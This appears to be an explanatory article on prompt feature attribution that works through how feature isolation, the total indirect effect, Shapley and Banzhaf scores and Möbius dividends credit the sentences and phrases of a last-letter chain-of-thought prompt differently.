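# Comparing Attribution Scores on One Prompt: Total Indirect Effect, Feature Isolation and Shapley-Based Scores

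## Measuring what each part of a prompt contributes

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. They give each part a score, such as each pixel in a photograph, each measurement in a row of patient data or each word in a text. For a large language model, the input is a prompt, and people who write prompts want to know which of their sentences affect the output.

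Many of these methods need no access to the model's internals. The experimenter deletes some of the input, runs the model again and compares the results. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described 26 existing methods this way and traced their differences to three choices: how a method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it turns the measurements into a score for each feature. Feature isolation, the total indirect effect and the Shapley value can share the first two choices, using the same deletions and the same measured outcomes, and still differ in how they calculate the scores.

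In a small example from *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) put four labelled film reviews into a prompt ahead of a new one ("I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!") and scored how much each of the four contributed to the model's confidence in the answer "Positive". All four scores were negative. The lowest, −0.2751, went to "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", labelled Positive, which most readers would have expected to raise the model's confidence. Much of the reason for measuring contributions is that guesses based on the wording can be wrong, as they would have been here.

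### Parts, subsets and the baseline

A part is a word, phrase, sentence, worked example or other piece of the prompt that the experimenter can keep or remove. The experimenter chooses where to divide the prompt, and any text outside the chosen parts stays in throughout. Miglani and colleagues warn against dividing it too finely. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and changing a single token can produce text that nobody would write. For example, replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast, FL" would probably name a Florida city that does not exist.

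A subset is any selection of parts that stays in the prompt while the experimenter removes the others. Game theorists call it a coalition because they treat the parts as players who earn a payoff together. Including the empty and full selections, *n* parts have 2ⁿ subsets, so three parts have 8 and ten have 1,024.

The baseline is the prompt without any of the parts under study. Write *a*(*S*) for the outcome, here accuracy, when only the parts in *S* remain, and ∅ for the empty subset. Then

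*v*(*S*) = *a*(*S*) − *a*(∅)

is the gain that the parts in *S* bring over the baseline. The total effect is *v*(*N*), where *N* is the set of all the parts; it is the whole gain from the baseline to the full prompt. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly without two optional sentences, 60% with the first of them and 70% with both. The total effect is 0.50, and *v* of the first sentence is 0.40.

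Some papers do not subtract the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), for example, defines the value of a subset as the model's prediction itself. This does not affect comparisons between two subsets, because the baseline cancels. The choice of baseline does matter, because every *v*(*S*) is a gain over that particular prompt. Miglani and colleagues used the request without any example reviews as their baseline. If they had kept two of the reviews in place throughout, the other two might well have received different scores.

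*v*(*S*) measures the effect of an edit to the text, so a large value does not show what happened inside the model. For example, a sentence can raise accuracy by supplying information, by showing the format of an answer or by repeating a useful word.

In this field, an axiom is a precise property that an attribution method either has or lacks, such as having scores that add up to the total effect. Mathematicians can prove that a formula satisfies an axiom without running a model. Sarpong and Commey conclude from this that when two methods explain the same prediction differently, asking which is correct is usually a badly posed question, leaving only a choice between sets of axioms.

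Such conflicts are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But common methods often differ in their baselines and in how they perturb the input, as well as in their scoring formulas, so this figure cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the formulas alone. An experimenter has to hold everything else fixed to measure that.

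### The last-letter experiment

In *The Weighted Möbius Score*, Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) measured what each part of a single prompt contributes. Their task was last-letter concatenation, which means joining the last letters of the words in a name. "Bill Gates" gives "ls", and "Waldo Schmidt" gives "ot". The task comes from Wei and colleagues' 2022 work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld used a one-shot version, with one worked example in the prompt, and sent it to gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at 0 the same prompt should nearly always produce the same response.

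The prompt takes the form of a short conversation. A user asks for the last letters of "Bill Gates", an assistant's reply (which the experimenters wrote) works out the answer, and the user then asks the question under test. Three sentences in the reply are the parts:

- #1: *The last letter of "Bill" is "l".*
- #2: *The last letter of "Gates" is "s".*
- #3: *Concatenating them is "ls".*

Every version of the prompt keeps the opening question about Bill Gates and the fixed text "The answer is ls", which comes after the three sentences. The baseline, with all three sentences removed, is therefore still a solved example without its working. So *v*(*S*) measures what the working adds to an example that already contains its answer. This matters especially for sentence #3, because its "ls" also appears in the fixed text.

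Deletion also makes some replies odd. With #1 alone, the assistant's reply gives the last letter of only one word, then a two-letter answer. With #3 alone, "them" refers to nothing.

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld used the first 100 questions of the dataset. They counted a response as correct if the right letters appeared in it. This rule is lenient because a response may contain any amount of other text, and a pair of letters such as "ot" can appear by chance inside an ordinary word. They averaged their scores over only the 77 questions that the model failed at the baseline. Baseline accuracy is therefore 0 by construction, which affects how well the scores describe the model's accuracy in general.

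Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld report each subset's accuracy minus the baseline accuracy, not the raw accuracy. With a baseline of 0, the two are equal, and multiplying by 77 gives the number of correct answers.

| Sentences kept | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| #1 | 1.000 | 77 |
| #2 | 0.987 | 76 |
| #3 | 0.571 | 44 |
| #1 and #2 | 1.000 | 77 |
| #1 and #3 | 1.000 | 77 |
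| #2 and #3 | 1.000 | 77 |
| #1, #2 and #3 | 1.000 | 77 |

The total effect is 1.000 because the model answers none of these questions correctly without the working and all of them with it. Sentence #1 alone has the same effect, and sentence #2 alone leaves one question wrong. Sentence #3, which mentions joining letters but doesn't show where they come from, leaves 33 questions wrong on its own, and adding either of the other sentences corrects all 33. The sentences' effects overlap heavily, and any two work as well as all three.

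### How far the 2023 numbers carry

The experiment is from 2023, and its model, gpt-3.5-turbo, is several generations old. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld cautioned that the results might not be replicable because the model is closed, and they based their argument on the comparison between scores. Jiang's master's thesis (2023), also titled *The Weighted Möbius Score*, describes the same experiment more fully and contains the same table, so it doesn't count as a second measurement. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repetition of the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026.

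The task is still in use. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, reached about 54% on last-letter concatenation with one example in the prompt and 55% with four, when it answered in ordinary language. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) lengthens the problem to ten words. Neither paper reports accuracy for separate sentences of the working. Repeating the measurement on a frontier model would also require a harder version of the task, because such a model can probably handle two-word names from the answered example alone. Hardly any question would then fail at the baseline, so there would be almost no gain to attribute.

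The closest recent work is *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026), which tests two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, on the query "3+2=". The query follows every subset of ten solved sums, five of them false, and at most one of seven short instructions, for a total of 8,192 prompts. The baseline is the query alone, and the outcome is the probability that the next token is "5", divided by its probability at the baseline.

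False sums did damage in both models, but two together tended to do less damage than their separate effects would predict. This was true of 11 of the 14 pairs of false sums that Lauziere and colleagues' selection procedure retained in Mistral-7B, and 7 of the 9 in GPT-OSS-20B. So the Bill Gates prompt is not the only one whose parts overlap. Lauziere and colleagues also checked their regression coefficients against Shapley values and found correlations of 0.969 and 0.997, but they did not compare either measure with feature isolation or the total indirect effect.

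Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, used correctness as the outcome, as Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld had, with 100 adjectives as the parts and the prompt without adjectives as the baseline. The five models included o3 and deepseek-r1. A hundred parts have about 10³⁰ subsets, so Malmqvist sampled 200 per question and estimated Shapley values from those. A few adjectives accounted for most of the measured effect, but they differed between models. The adjective rankings for o3 and deepseek-r1 had a correlation of −0.036, compared with 0.440 for o3 and gpt-4o-mini, which come from the same developer. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since 100 values were estimated from 200 samples on each question, but it is still a reason to be wary of applying one model's scores to another.

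The eight accuracies from 2023 are therefore best used as a worked example. They are real measurements, there are few enough to check every calculation by hand, and the overlap in them is large enough to make the scores differ widely.

### One sentence, three scores

Feature isolation measures how much sentence #1 contributed by comparing the prompt that keeps only #1 with the baseline. Accuracy rises from 0 to 1.000, so the score is 1.000.

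The total indirect effect (TIE) instead compares accuracy on the full prompt with accuracy on the prompt without #1. Accuracy is 1.000 in both cases because #2 and #3 together are sufficient, so #1 scores 0.000.

The Shapley value of #1 is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the experimenter could put the three sentences back. This value is 0.407.

Sentence #1 accounts for the entire gain under the first score, none of it under the second, and about two fifths under the third. All three scores are computed correctly from the same table. They differ because each formula handles the overlap between sentences differently, so running more questions through the model would make the accuracies more precise but would not make the scores agree.

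## Splitting accuracy into single and joint effects

Any score for sentence #1 depends on how much of the gain that #1 shares with #2 and #3 is credited to #1. We can measure this shared gain before choosing a score by splitting the total effect into one piece for each part alone and one for each combination of parts. Game theorists call these pieces dividends.

A single part's dividend is its gain over the baseline. A pair's dividend is the pair's gain minus the two single gains. Suppose one sentence adds 0.30 to accuracy and another adds 0.20. If they add 0.50 together, the pair's dividend is 0; if they add 0.60, it is 0.10; and if they add 0.35, it is −0.15.

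### Computing the seven dividends

The same rule works for a subset *S* of any size:

*d*(*S*) = *v*(*S*) − Σ *d*(*T*)

The sum runs over every subset *T* of *S* except *S* itself, and *d*(∅) is 0. The calculation starts with the single parts and works upwards. For the three sentences of the Bill Gates prompt, it gives:

| Subset | Gain *v* | Calculation | Dividend | In questions (of 77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
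| #1 | 1.000 | | 1.000 | 77 |
| #2 | 0.987 | | 0.987 | 76 |
| #3 | 0.571 | | 0.571 | 44 |
| #1 and #2 | 1.000 | 1.000 − 1.000 − 0.987 | −0.987 | −76 |
| #1 and #3 | 1.000 | 1.000 − 1.000 − 0.571 | −0.571 | −44 |
| #2 and #3 | 1.000 | 1.000 − 0.987 − 0.571 | −0.558 | −43 |
| all three | 1.000 | 1.000 − 2.558 + 2.116 | 0.558 | 43 |

In the last row, 2.558 is the sum of the single dividends and −2.116 is the sum of the pair dividends.

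A second formula gives any dividend directly from the gains, without the smaller dividends:

*d*(*S*) = Σ (−1)ˢ⁻ᵗ *v*(*T*)

Here *T* runs over all subsets of *S*, including *S* itself, and *s* and *t* are the numbers of parts in *S* and *T*. The signs alternate with the size of *T*. For all three sentences, the formula gives the gain of the full set minus the sum of the pairs' gains plus the sum of the single sentences' gains, which is 1.000 − 3.000 + 2.558 = 0.558. This is the inclusion-exclusion rule for counting the members of overlapping groups.

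Moving the sum in the first formula to the other side shows that *v*(*S*) equals the sum of the dividends of all subsets of *S*. For the full set of parts, the dividends therefore add up to the total effect, which here is 2.558 − 2.116 + 0.558 = 1.000. This holds for any table of accuracies because it only rearranges the definition. This identity also explains why the two formulas agree. Writing each *v*(*T*) in the alternating sum as a sum of dividends makes the dividend of every smaller subset appear equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so only *d*(*S*) remains.

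Dividends correspond to interaction terms in regression. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld use the example of a polynomial in two variables, where removing a variable means setting it to 0. The pair's dividend is then the term that contains the product *x*₁*x*₂, and each variable's dividend is the sum of the terms that contain only that variable.

Dividends leave nothing out, but every subset has its own, and most people who edit prompts want one number per part.

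### Three names for one quantity

The dividend has different names in mathematics, game theory and epidemiology. In combinatorics, it is the result of the Möbius transform, which undoes summing over subsets, so Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call it the Möbius score. John Harsanyi introduced it into game theory in 1958 as the surplus a coalition earns beyond what its smaller coalitions account for.

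The third name, mediated interaction, comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how a treatment affects an outcome through intermediate variables called mediators. Tyler VanderWeele proposed mediated interaction in 2013. Later authors extended it to as many as three mediators, and Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld generalised it to any number. When they apply it to a prompt, the treatment is the switch from the baseline to the full prompt, and the parts are the mediators. Standard mediation models also allow the treatment to affect the outcome directly, but this one does not because, as Jiang's thesis explains, an input has no effect apart from that of its features.

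### Reading the signs

Two toy prompts show what positive and negative dividends mean. In both, the question is what discount a customer called Anna gets, and there are two optional sentences.

In the AND prompt, the sentences are "Anna is a gold member" and "Gold members get 15% off". Accuracy is 0 with either sentence alone and 1 with both, so each single dividend is 0 and the joint dividend is 1. This positive joint dividend is synergy, because the model needs both sentences to answer correctly.

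In the OR prompt, the sentences are "Anna gets 15% off" and "Anna's discount is 15%". Accuracy is 1 with either sentence or both, so the dividends are 1 for each sentence and −1 for the pair. The −1 corrects for counting the same gain twice. It does not mean that the sentences interfere with each other, since accuracy is as high with both as with one.

In a post on attributing a model's behaviour to interactions, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give a natural example of redundancy. A classifier decides whether a long sentence is in French. Replacing one word with an English word makes almost no difference, but replacing all of them changes the answer. They add that not measuring interactions amounts to assuming they are zero. Under that assumption, the predicted accuracy for the Bill Gates prompt would be 2.558, or about 256%.

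A pair dividend can also be negative because the output is already close to its limit. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) traces negative dividends either to this or to parts that do the same job. Its example of an output near its limit is 10·σ(7*x*₁ + 6*x*₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1. The two variables are simply added inside σ, yet their joint dividend is −4.96 because either one alone brings the output close to its maximum.

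Accuracy also can't exceed 1.000. Sentence #1 reaches that alone, so no pair that includes it can score higher, and −0.987 is the highest dividend that #1 and #2 could have had. Sentence #2 may duplicate the effect of #1, or it may add something that would help only on harder questions. Accuracy on these 77 questions can't distinguish between these possibilities.

With three parts, the signs are harder to interpret. If the OR prompt has a third sentence that also states Anna's discount, each single dividend is 1 and each pair's is −1, so the triple's is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. If the model instead needs three separate facts, all the single and pair dividends are 0, and the triple's is again 1. Complete redundancy and complete synergy therefore produce the same triple dividend, and only the single and pair dividends distinguish them. If any two of three sentences are enough but one is not, each pair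 has a dividend of 1 and the triple has −2.

The 0.558 for the three Bill Gates sentences therefore does not indicate synergy, as counting questions confirms. Sentence #1 alone and every pair succeed on all questions. A question's triple dividend is then +1 if #2 and #3 each succeed alone, 0 if only one of them does and −1 if neither does. Sentence #2 fails on just one question. If #3 succeeds on that question, 43 questions contribute +1. If #3 fails there too, 44 questions contribute +1 and one contributes −1. Both cases give 43/77, or 0.558. Every question that contributes +1 is one where any of the three sentences is enough by itself.

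### From dividends to a score for each part

Most of the scores in use for single parts can be written as a weighted sum of dividends:

score of part *i* = Σ *w*(*T*) *d*(*T*), over all subsets *T* that contain *i*

This is the single-part case of Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld's weighted Möbius score. The scores use the same dividends and differ only in the weight *w*(*T*), which sets how much of a joint effect goes to each part involved in it.

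The weights follow from a simple fact about adding a part. If the prompt already contains the parts in *R*, adding part *i* changes accuracy by the sum of *d*(*T*) over those subsets *T* that contain *i* and whose other members are all in *R*. A joint effect appears only when its last member arrives. So the weight of *T* is the chance that the rest of *T* is already in the prompt when *i* arrives, and each score makes a different choice of *R*:

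- The pure indirect effect (PIE), which is the feature isolation score of a single part, adds *i* to the baseline. *R* is empty, so only the part's own dividend counts.
- The total indirect effect (TIE) adds *i* to a prompt that contains all the other parts. The rest of *T* is always there, so every weight is 1.
- The Shapley value adds the parts in random order. If *T* has *t* members, *i* is the last of them to arrive in one order out of *t*.
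- The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, averages over all subsets of the other parts and counts each subset equally. This amounts to tossing a coin for each other part, and all *t* − 1 of them are present with probability 1/2ᵗ⁻¹.

Multiplying a weight by the number of parts that receive it gives the number of times the scores count a joint effect in total.

| Score | Weight for a subset of *t* parts | Times a joint effect counts in total (*t* ≥ 2) |
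|---|---|---|
| PIE | 1 if *t* = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/*t* | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ | *t*/2ᵗ⁻¹ |
| TIE | 1 | *t* |

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld write that the Shapley value distributes interaction effects and that TIE magnifies them. The last column lets us define both terms precisely. A score distributes a joint effect if the shares add up to exactly that effect, and magnifies it if they add up to more. PIE drops joint effects. The Banzhaf value distributes the joint effect of a pair, but its shares add up to only three quarters of the joint effect of a triple and half that of a four-part subset.

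In the AND prompt, TIE gives each sentence the whole joint effect of 1, so the two scores add up to 2 although accuracy rose by only 1. In the OR prompt, the joint effect is negative. TIE subtracts the full 1 from each sentence, so both scores are 0 and add up to less than the rise in accuracy.

The scores of sentence #1 now follow from its four dividends:

- PIE: 1.000
- Shapley value: 1.000 − 0.987/2 − 0.571/2 + 0.558/3 = 0.407
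- Banzhaf value: 1.000 − 0.987/2 − 0.571/2 + 0.558/4 = 0.360
- TIE: 1.000 − 0.987 − 0.571 + 0.558 = 0.000

The general framework also covers scores for groups of parts. Its weights then depend on two subsets, the group *S* that receives the score and the subset *T* whose dividend is weighted. For example, the feature isolation score of a group gives weight 1 to every *T* inside the group and 0 to all others. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call a method "faithful" if its weight is 0 whenever *S* and *T* share no parts. A method can meet this condition on its formula without giving a true account of how the model works.

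Some methods do not fit the framework. ArchDetect, which looks for pairs of interacting features, squares sums of dividends, so no set of weights can reproduce it.

### Phrases within one sentence

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld repeated the experiment on a smaller scale. They divided sentence #1 into a noun phrase (The last letter), a prepositional phrase (of "Bill") and a verb phrase (is "l"), and measured accuracy for every combination. Sentences #2 and #3 must have been absent throughout, because accuracy could not have risen any further with them present. The model failed 76 questions at the baseline, compared with 77 in the earlier experiment, which they attribute to randomness in its answers.

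| Phrases kept | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 76 | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun phrase | 0.605 | 46 | 0.605 |
| prepositional phrase | 0.855 | 65 | 0.855 |
| verb phrase | 1.000 | 76 | 1.000 |
| noun and prepositional | 0.895 | 68 | −0.566 |
| noun and verb | 0.987 | 75 | −0.618 |
| prepositional and verb | 0.987 | 75 | −0.868 |
| all three | 0.987 | 75 | 0.579 |

The signs follow the same pattern as for the sentences, and for the same reason. Each phrase alone produces much of the effect, and their effects overlap heavily. Only removing the verb phrase lowers the accuracy of the full sentence, and by just 0.092. The verb phrase alone leads to one more correct answer than the full sentence, but that difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

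The model needs surprisingly little text to answer correctly. With only the verb phrase, the assistant's example reply is the fragment *is "l"* followed by "The answer is ls". The model answers all 76 questions correctly with this reply. "The last letter", which contains no name and no letter to copy, is enough for 46 of them.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) suggests that a complex chain-of-thought prompt may contain a "minimal causal core" that preserves its performance. A prompt with redundant parts may have several such cores. In the sentence experiment, the model answers every question correctly with #1 alone and also with #2 and #3 together, although these two selections share no text.

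### Whether key phrases do the work

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld infer from the phrase table that a chain-of-thought prompt may work by emphasising key phrases rather than by guiding the model through step-by-step reasoning. In his thesis, Jiang makes the stronger claim that the phrases affect the prediction regardless of order or logical structure.

The measurements support the narrower claim that this model did not need a complete sentence. The experiment deletes phrases but never rearranges them, so it does not test whether their order matters. It also has no control that replaces the phrases with irrelevant words. At the baseline, the example reply goes straight to the answer, and almost any text in front of "The answer is ls" might encourage the model to write something before answering. Accuracy alone cannot rule out that the model then wrote out the last letter of each word and joined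 them, in which case the answers would still come from step-by-step reasoning, but in the model's response rather than in the example.

The study that Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld cite in support points towards this second reading. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote worked examples so that the reasoning was invalid but the final answer was still right. In one example, the problem is to find how many chocolates remain after Leah, who had 32, and her sister, who had 42, eat 35. The rewritten solution calculates how many more the sister had, adds 35 to the difference, and then uses an unexplained number to reach 39.

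On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% with examples that gave only answers, 48.5% with examples that included valid reasoning, and 39.5% with examples that included invalid reasoning. The invalid examples kept 81% of the accuracy reached with valid ones, and about 73% of the gain over answers alone. But when the model answered correctly, its own reasoning was nearly always sound and very different from the reasoning in the examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason during training and that the examples mainly showed it the output format.

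Their results also count against the stronger wording in the thesis. When they scrambled the order of both the numbers and the surrounding text in the examples, accuracy fell to 23.1%. When they made both irrelevant to the question, it fell to 11.0%, below the score for examples without any reasoning. They did not test last-letter concatenation, explaining that nearly every step has the form "The last letter of X is Y", which leaves hardly any order or variety to disrupt. So their study cannot directly confirm a claim about the Bill Gates prompt.

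*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) comes closer to the right model. It reports that the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed when the examples' reasoning was invalid, and it too concludes that the examples mainly control the form of the output.

Later work on stronger models supports the same explanation. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that part of the apparent benefit of worked examples on GSM8K came from the scoring software, which took the last number in a response as the answer. Models that had seen no examples often put their answer in a box elsewhere. After the scoring was corrected, recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series generally did at least as well with only an instruction to reason step by step as they did with examples. Older and weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B, still gained from examples. Jiang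 and Steinert-Threlkeld's lenient scoring rule avoids this error, but a model that wrote "o-t" instead of "ot" would presumably still have failed.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for key phrases. Wang and Wei had a model write out its reasoning for a question, altered the text, and gave it to a model that had to answer the same question. In one configuration, with 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Accuracy was 83.5% when the sentences were shuffled, 78.3% when blocks of three words were shuffled, and 69.6% when all the words were shuffled. The three-word blocks therefore kept 83% of the gain from the original reasoning. Wikipedia passages on the same topic, a control that the phrase experiment lacks, produced almost no gain.

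However, the text that Wang and Wei shuffled was about the question being asked, so its fragments could contain information that helped answer it. The Bill Gates example contains nothing about Waldo Schmidt, so short fragments of it must help in some other way, most likely by showing the model what kind of response to give.

Worked examples may no longer help current models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly reason in steps without being told to, and attributes the remaining gains to the quality of the examples, though it tested models only on GSM8K. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues gave reasoning models detailed solutions to closely related problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one such solution reduced accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three reduced it by up to 35%. The models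 tended to treat the new problem as the old one and copy the steps from the example.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that worked examples had mixed effects across three small models and five tasks. A prompt with three worked examples had a higher average score than a simple prompt in 7 of the 15 model-task combinations. On the MATH500 problems, the examples raised Gemma 4's accuracy from 67.7% to 77.9% but lowered Ministral 3's from 87.5% to 68.1%. If an example lowers accuracy, its total effect is negative, and so is the sum of its dividends.

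## Feature isolation, or testing each part alone

A part's feature isolation score is its gain over the baseline when the experimenter removes all the other parts. If the score equals the total effect, the part is enough by itself to produce that effect. If the score is 0, the part changes nothing without the others.

Feature isolation takes *n* + 1 measurements for *n* parts, including the baseline. Ten parts take 11 measurements, compared with 1,024 for a full set of dividends.

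### From single parts to groups

Feature isolation scores each part by its pure indirect effect (PIE). In causal mediation analysis, this is the effect of switching one mediator to its treated value while all the others keep their untreated values. A prompt part's treated value is "present" and its untreated value is "removed", so measuring its PIE means adding that part alone while all the others stay removed. Researchers who study a network's internals compute this effect by patching one component into a corrupted run.

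The score of a group *S*, called ArchAttribute, is *v*(*S*), the sum of all the dividends inside the group. For sentences #2 and #3 of the Bill Gates prompt, that is 0.987 + 0.571 − 0.558 = 1.000. The sum excludes dividends that involve #1, because #1 is absent from both of the prompts being compared.

### The Archipelago argument

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, a framework with two parts. ArchDetect finds groups of interacting features, and ArchAttribute then scores each group with all other features set to their baseline values.

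Tsang and colleagues use the example of the phrase "not very bad", given to a model that rates sentiment. The baseline replaces each word with a blank. If "not" stays in the text while we score "very bad", it interacts with those two words, and small changes to "not" cause large changes in the prediction. The score therefore partly reflects "not". Small changes stop having this effect as "not" moves towards the blank in the model's embedding space, where the model represents words as lists of numbers. They conclude that a blank does not specifically interact with "very bad", so a score measured among blanks reflects only those two words.

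They also argue that the strength of an interaction is a poor score for a group. Suppose a negative review contains both "bad" and "awful", and each word alone moves the sentiment by −0.6 but the two together move it by −0.9. The pair's dividend is then +0.3, because the second word adds less than it would alone. An explanation that marked "bad, awful" as positive would confuse most readers. The isolation score is −0.9, which has the sign they would expect.

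Tsang and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They compared the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores with human sentiment ratings of the same phrases. The correlation with the ratings was 0.836 for isolation, 0.639 for removing the phrase from the full sentence, and 0.286 for the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which is based on joint effects. For single words, they compared the scores with the coefficients of a linear model that ignores word order, and isolation again had the highest correlation, at 0.809.

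However, both benchmarks favour isolation, because a phrase rating describes the sentiment of the phrase itself and a linear model of this kind gives a word the same weight wherever it occurs. The results are good evidence that isolation captures how the model treats a phrase on its own, but much weaker evidence of what the phrase does in a particular sentence.

Tsang and colleagues also prove that the group scores add up to the total effect if the groups do not overlap or interact. The model's output is then a sum of separate functions, one for each group. When the experimenter restores one group, the terms for the others do not change, so they cancel. ArchDetect is meant to find such groups by merging any interacting pairs that share a feature.

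On the Bill Gates prompt, this would produce a single group. ArchDetect squares a pair's joint effect at the baseline and its joint effect with everything else present, then averages the two squares. For the accuracies, the averages are 0.579 for #1 and #2, 0.163 for #1 and #3, and 0.156 for #2 and #3. Any two of these pairs share a sentence, so all three sentences merge into one group. The scores add up to the total effect only because this group's score, 1.000, is the total effect.

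The same condition is also a problem for "not very bad". Since "not" interacts with "very bad", merging should put all three words in one group, and "very bad" would never receive its own score. When the condition holds, Tsang and colleagues show that removing a group from the full input gives the same score as isolating it, so their proof gives no reason to prefer isolation over removal. The two methods differ only when groups interact, and then neither method's scores are guaranteed to add up.

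### When the context gives a phrase its meaning

The main objection to isolation is that a part may get its meaning from its context. In "not very bad", the words "very bad" are part of mild praise. Suppose the model rates the blank baseline at 0, "not" alone at −0.1, "very bad" alone at −0.8 and the whole phrase at +0.1. The isolation score of "very bad" is −0.8, yet adding it to "not" raises the rating by 0.2. The isolation scores of "not" and "very bad" sum to −0.9, although the model rates the whole phrase as slightly positive.

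Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld found a similar pattern in a larger version of BERT, using the model's internal representations of the words as the parts. In one sentence, "not" and "bad" each had a negative PIE, but their joint dividend was strongly positive, so testing each word alone would miss the negation.

Supporters of isolation know that context changes a phrase's effect. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) notes that two phrases may become much more or less important when they combine, but it still lists context independence among the properties that a phrase score should have. Apart from effects of position, "very bad" has the same isolation score in "not very bad" as in "really very bad". This is useful for studying how the model treats the phrase in general, but it is a drawback when explaining one prediction.

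In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) measured a feature's effect twice on tabular data, once with only that feature taken from a person's record and once with the rest of the record included. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large effect alone, which was the same for every smoker because it depends only on the smoking entry. But the difference between the two effects changed sign at a body-mass index of 30, so isolation overstates what smoking adds to the predicted charge for smokers on one side of that value and understates it for those on the other.

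Oh also measures the effect of everything except the feature, and uses it with the isolation score and the effect in context to label how the feature acts. Sentence #1 has an effect of 1.000 alone and 0.000 in context, and the other two sentences have an effect of 1.000 without it. Under Oh's rules, this makes #1 "redundant", because its effect disappears in context and the other sentences reproduce it. Each sentence in the AND prompt has an effect of 0 alone and 1 in context, and the rest of the prompt has an effect of 0 without it, which makes the sentence "amplified". The isolation score alone is not enough to assign either label. In tests on fitted models with known rules, the labels were right for 98% of amplified features but only 74% of redundant ones.

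### Counting redundant work repeatedly and missing synergy

In the OR prompt, each sentence has an isolation score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although accuracy rises by only 1. In the AND prompt, both sentences score 0, so the scores account for none of the rise in accuracy.

The Bill Gates prompt behaves like the OR prompt. Its three sentences score 1.000, 0.987 and 0.571, which add up to 2.558 against a total effect of 1.000. This amounts to credit for 77 + 76 + 44 = 197 correct answers when only 77 are possible, because isolation counts a question once for every sentence that is enough to answer it. The scores for the phrases of sentence #1 also add up to too much, 2.460 against a total effect of 0.987. Rescaling could make the scores add up to the total effect, but it would not show which sentences overlap.

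The size of the error follows from the dividends:

sum of isolation scores − total effect = −(sum of the dividends of all subsets with two or more parts)

For the three sentences, the right-hand side is −(−2.116 + 0.558) = 1.558. Redundant pairs raise the sum relative to the total effect, and synergistic pairs lower it.

Since these errors have opposite signs, they can cancel. For example, a prompt might have four sentences. Half of the questions are about Anna's discount, which two of the sentences each state in full. The other half are about Ben's discount, which the model can work out only by using both remaining sentences. Each sentence that states Anna's discount scores 0.5 in isolation, and the other two score 0. The scores add up to 1, which is the correct total effect, even though they count Anna's discount twice and leave out Ben's, so checking only the sum would not reveal the errors.

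Missed synergy matters in practice when a model answers from several documents. *TracLLM* (2025) addresses how to find the texts in a long context that led to a given output. One method it considers scores each text by the probability of the output when that text is the only context. This works when a single text can lead to the output. If two texts support the output only in combination, each may score low and look irrelevant.

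Whether isolation misses a joint effect also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the choice of baseline with the product *x*₁*x*₂, where both variables equal 1 in the input. Restoring either variable alone leaves the product at 0 if the baseline is (0, 0), but restoring *x*₂ alone raises it to 1 if the baseline is (1, 0). Similarly, if the experimenter made "Anna is a gold member" part of the fixed text, the isolation score of "Gold members get 15% off" would rise from 0 to 1, even though the model and the full prompt would be unchanged.

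### What a group's score leaves open

Scoring pairs as well as single parts captures the synergy that single-part scores miss, since the two sentences of the AND prompt score 1 as a pair. But a pair's score does not show how its members produced the gain. In a third toy prompt, one sentence gives Anna's discount and another gives Ben's, and half of the questions are about Anna and half about Ben.

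| Prompt | First sentence alone | Second sentence alone | Pair's isolation score | Pair's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two customers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

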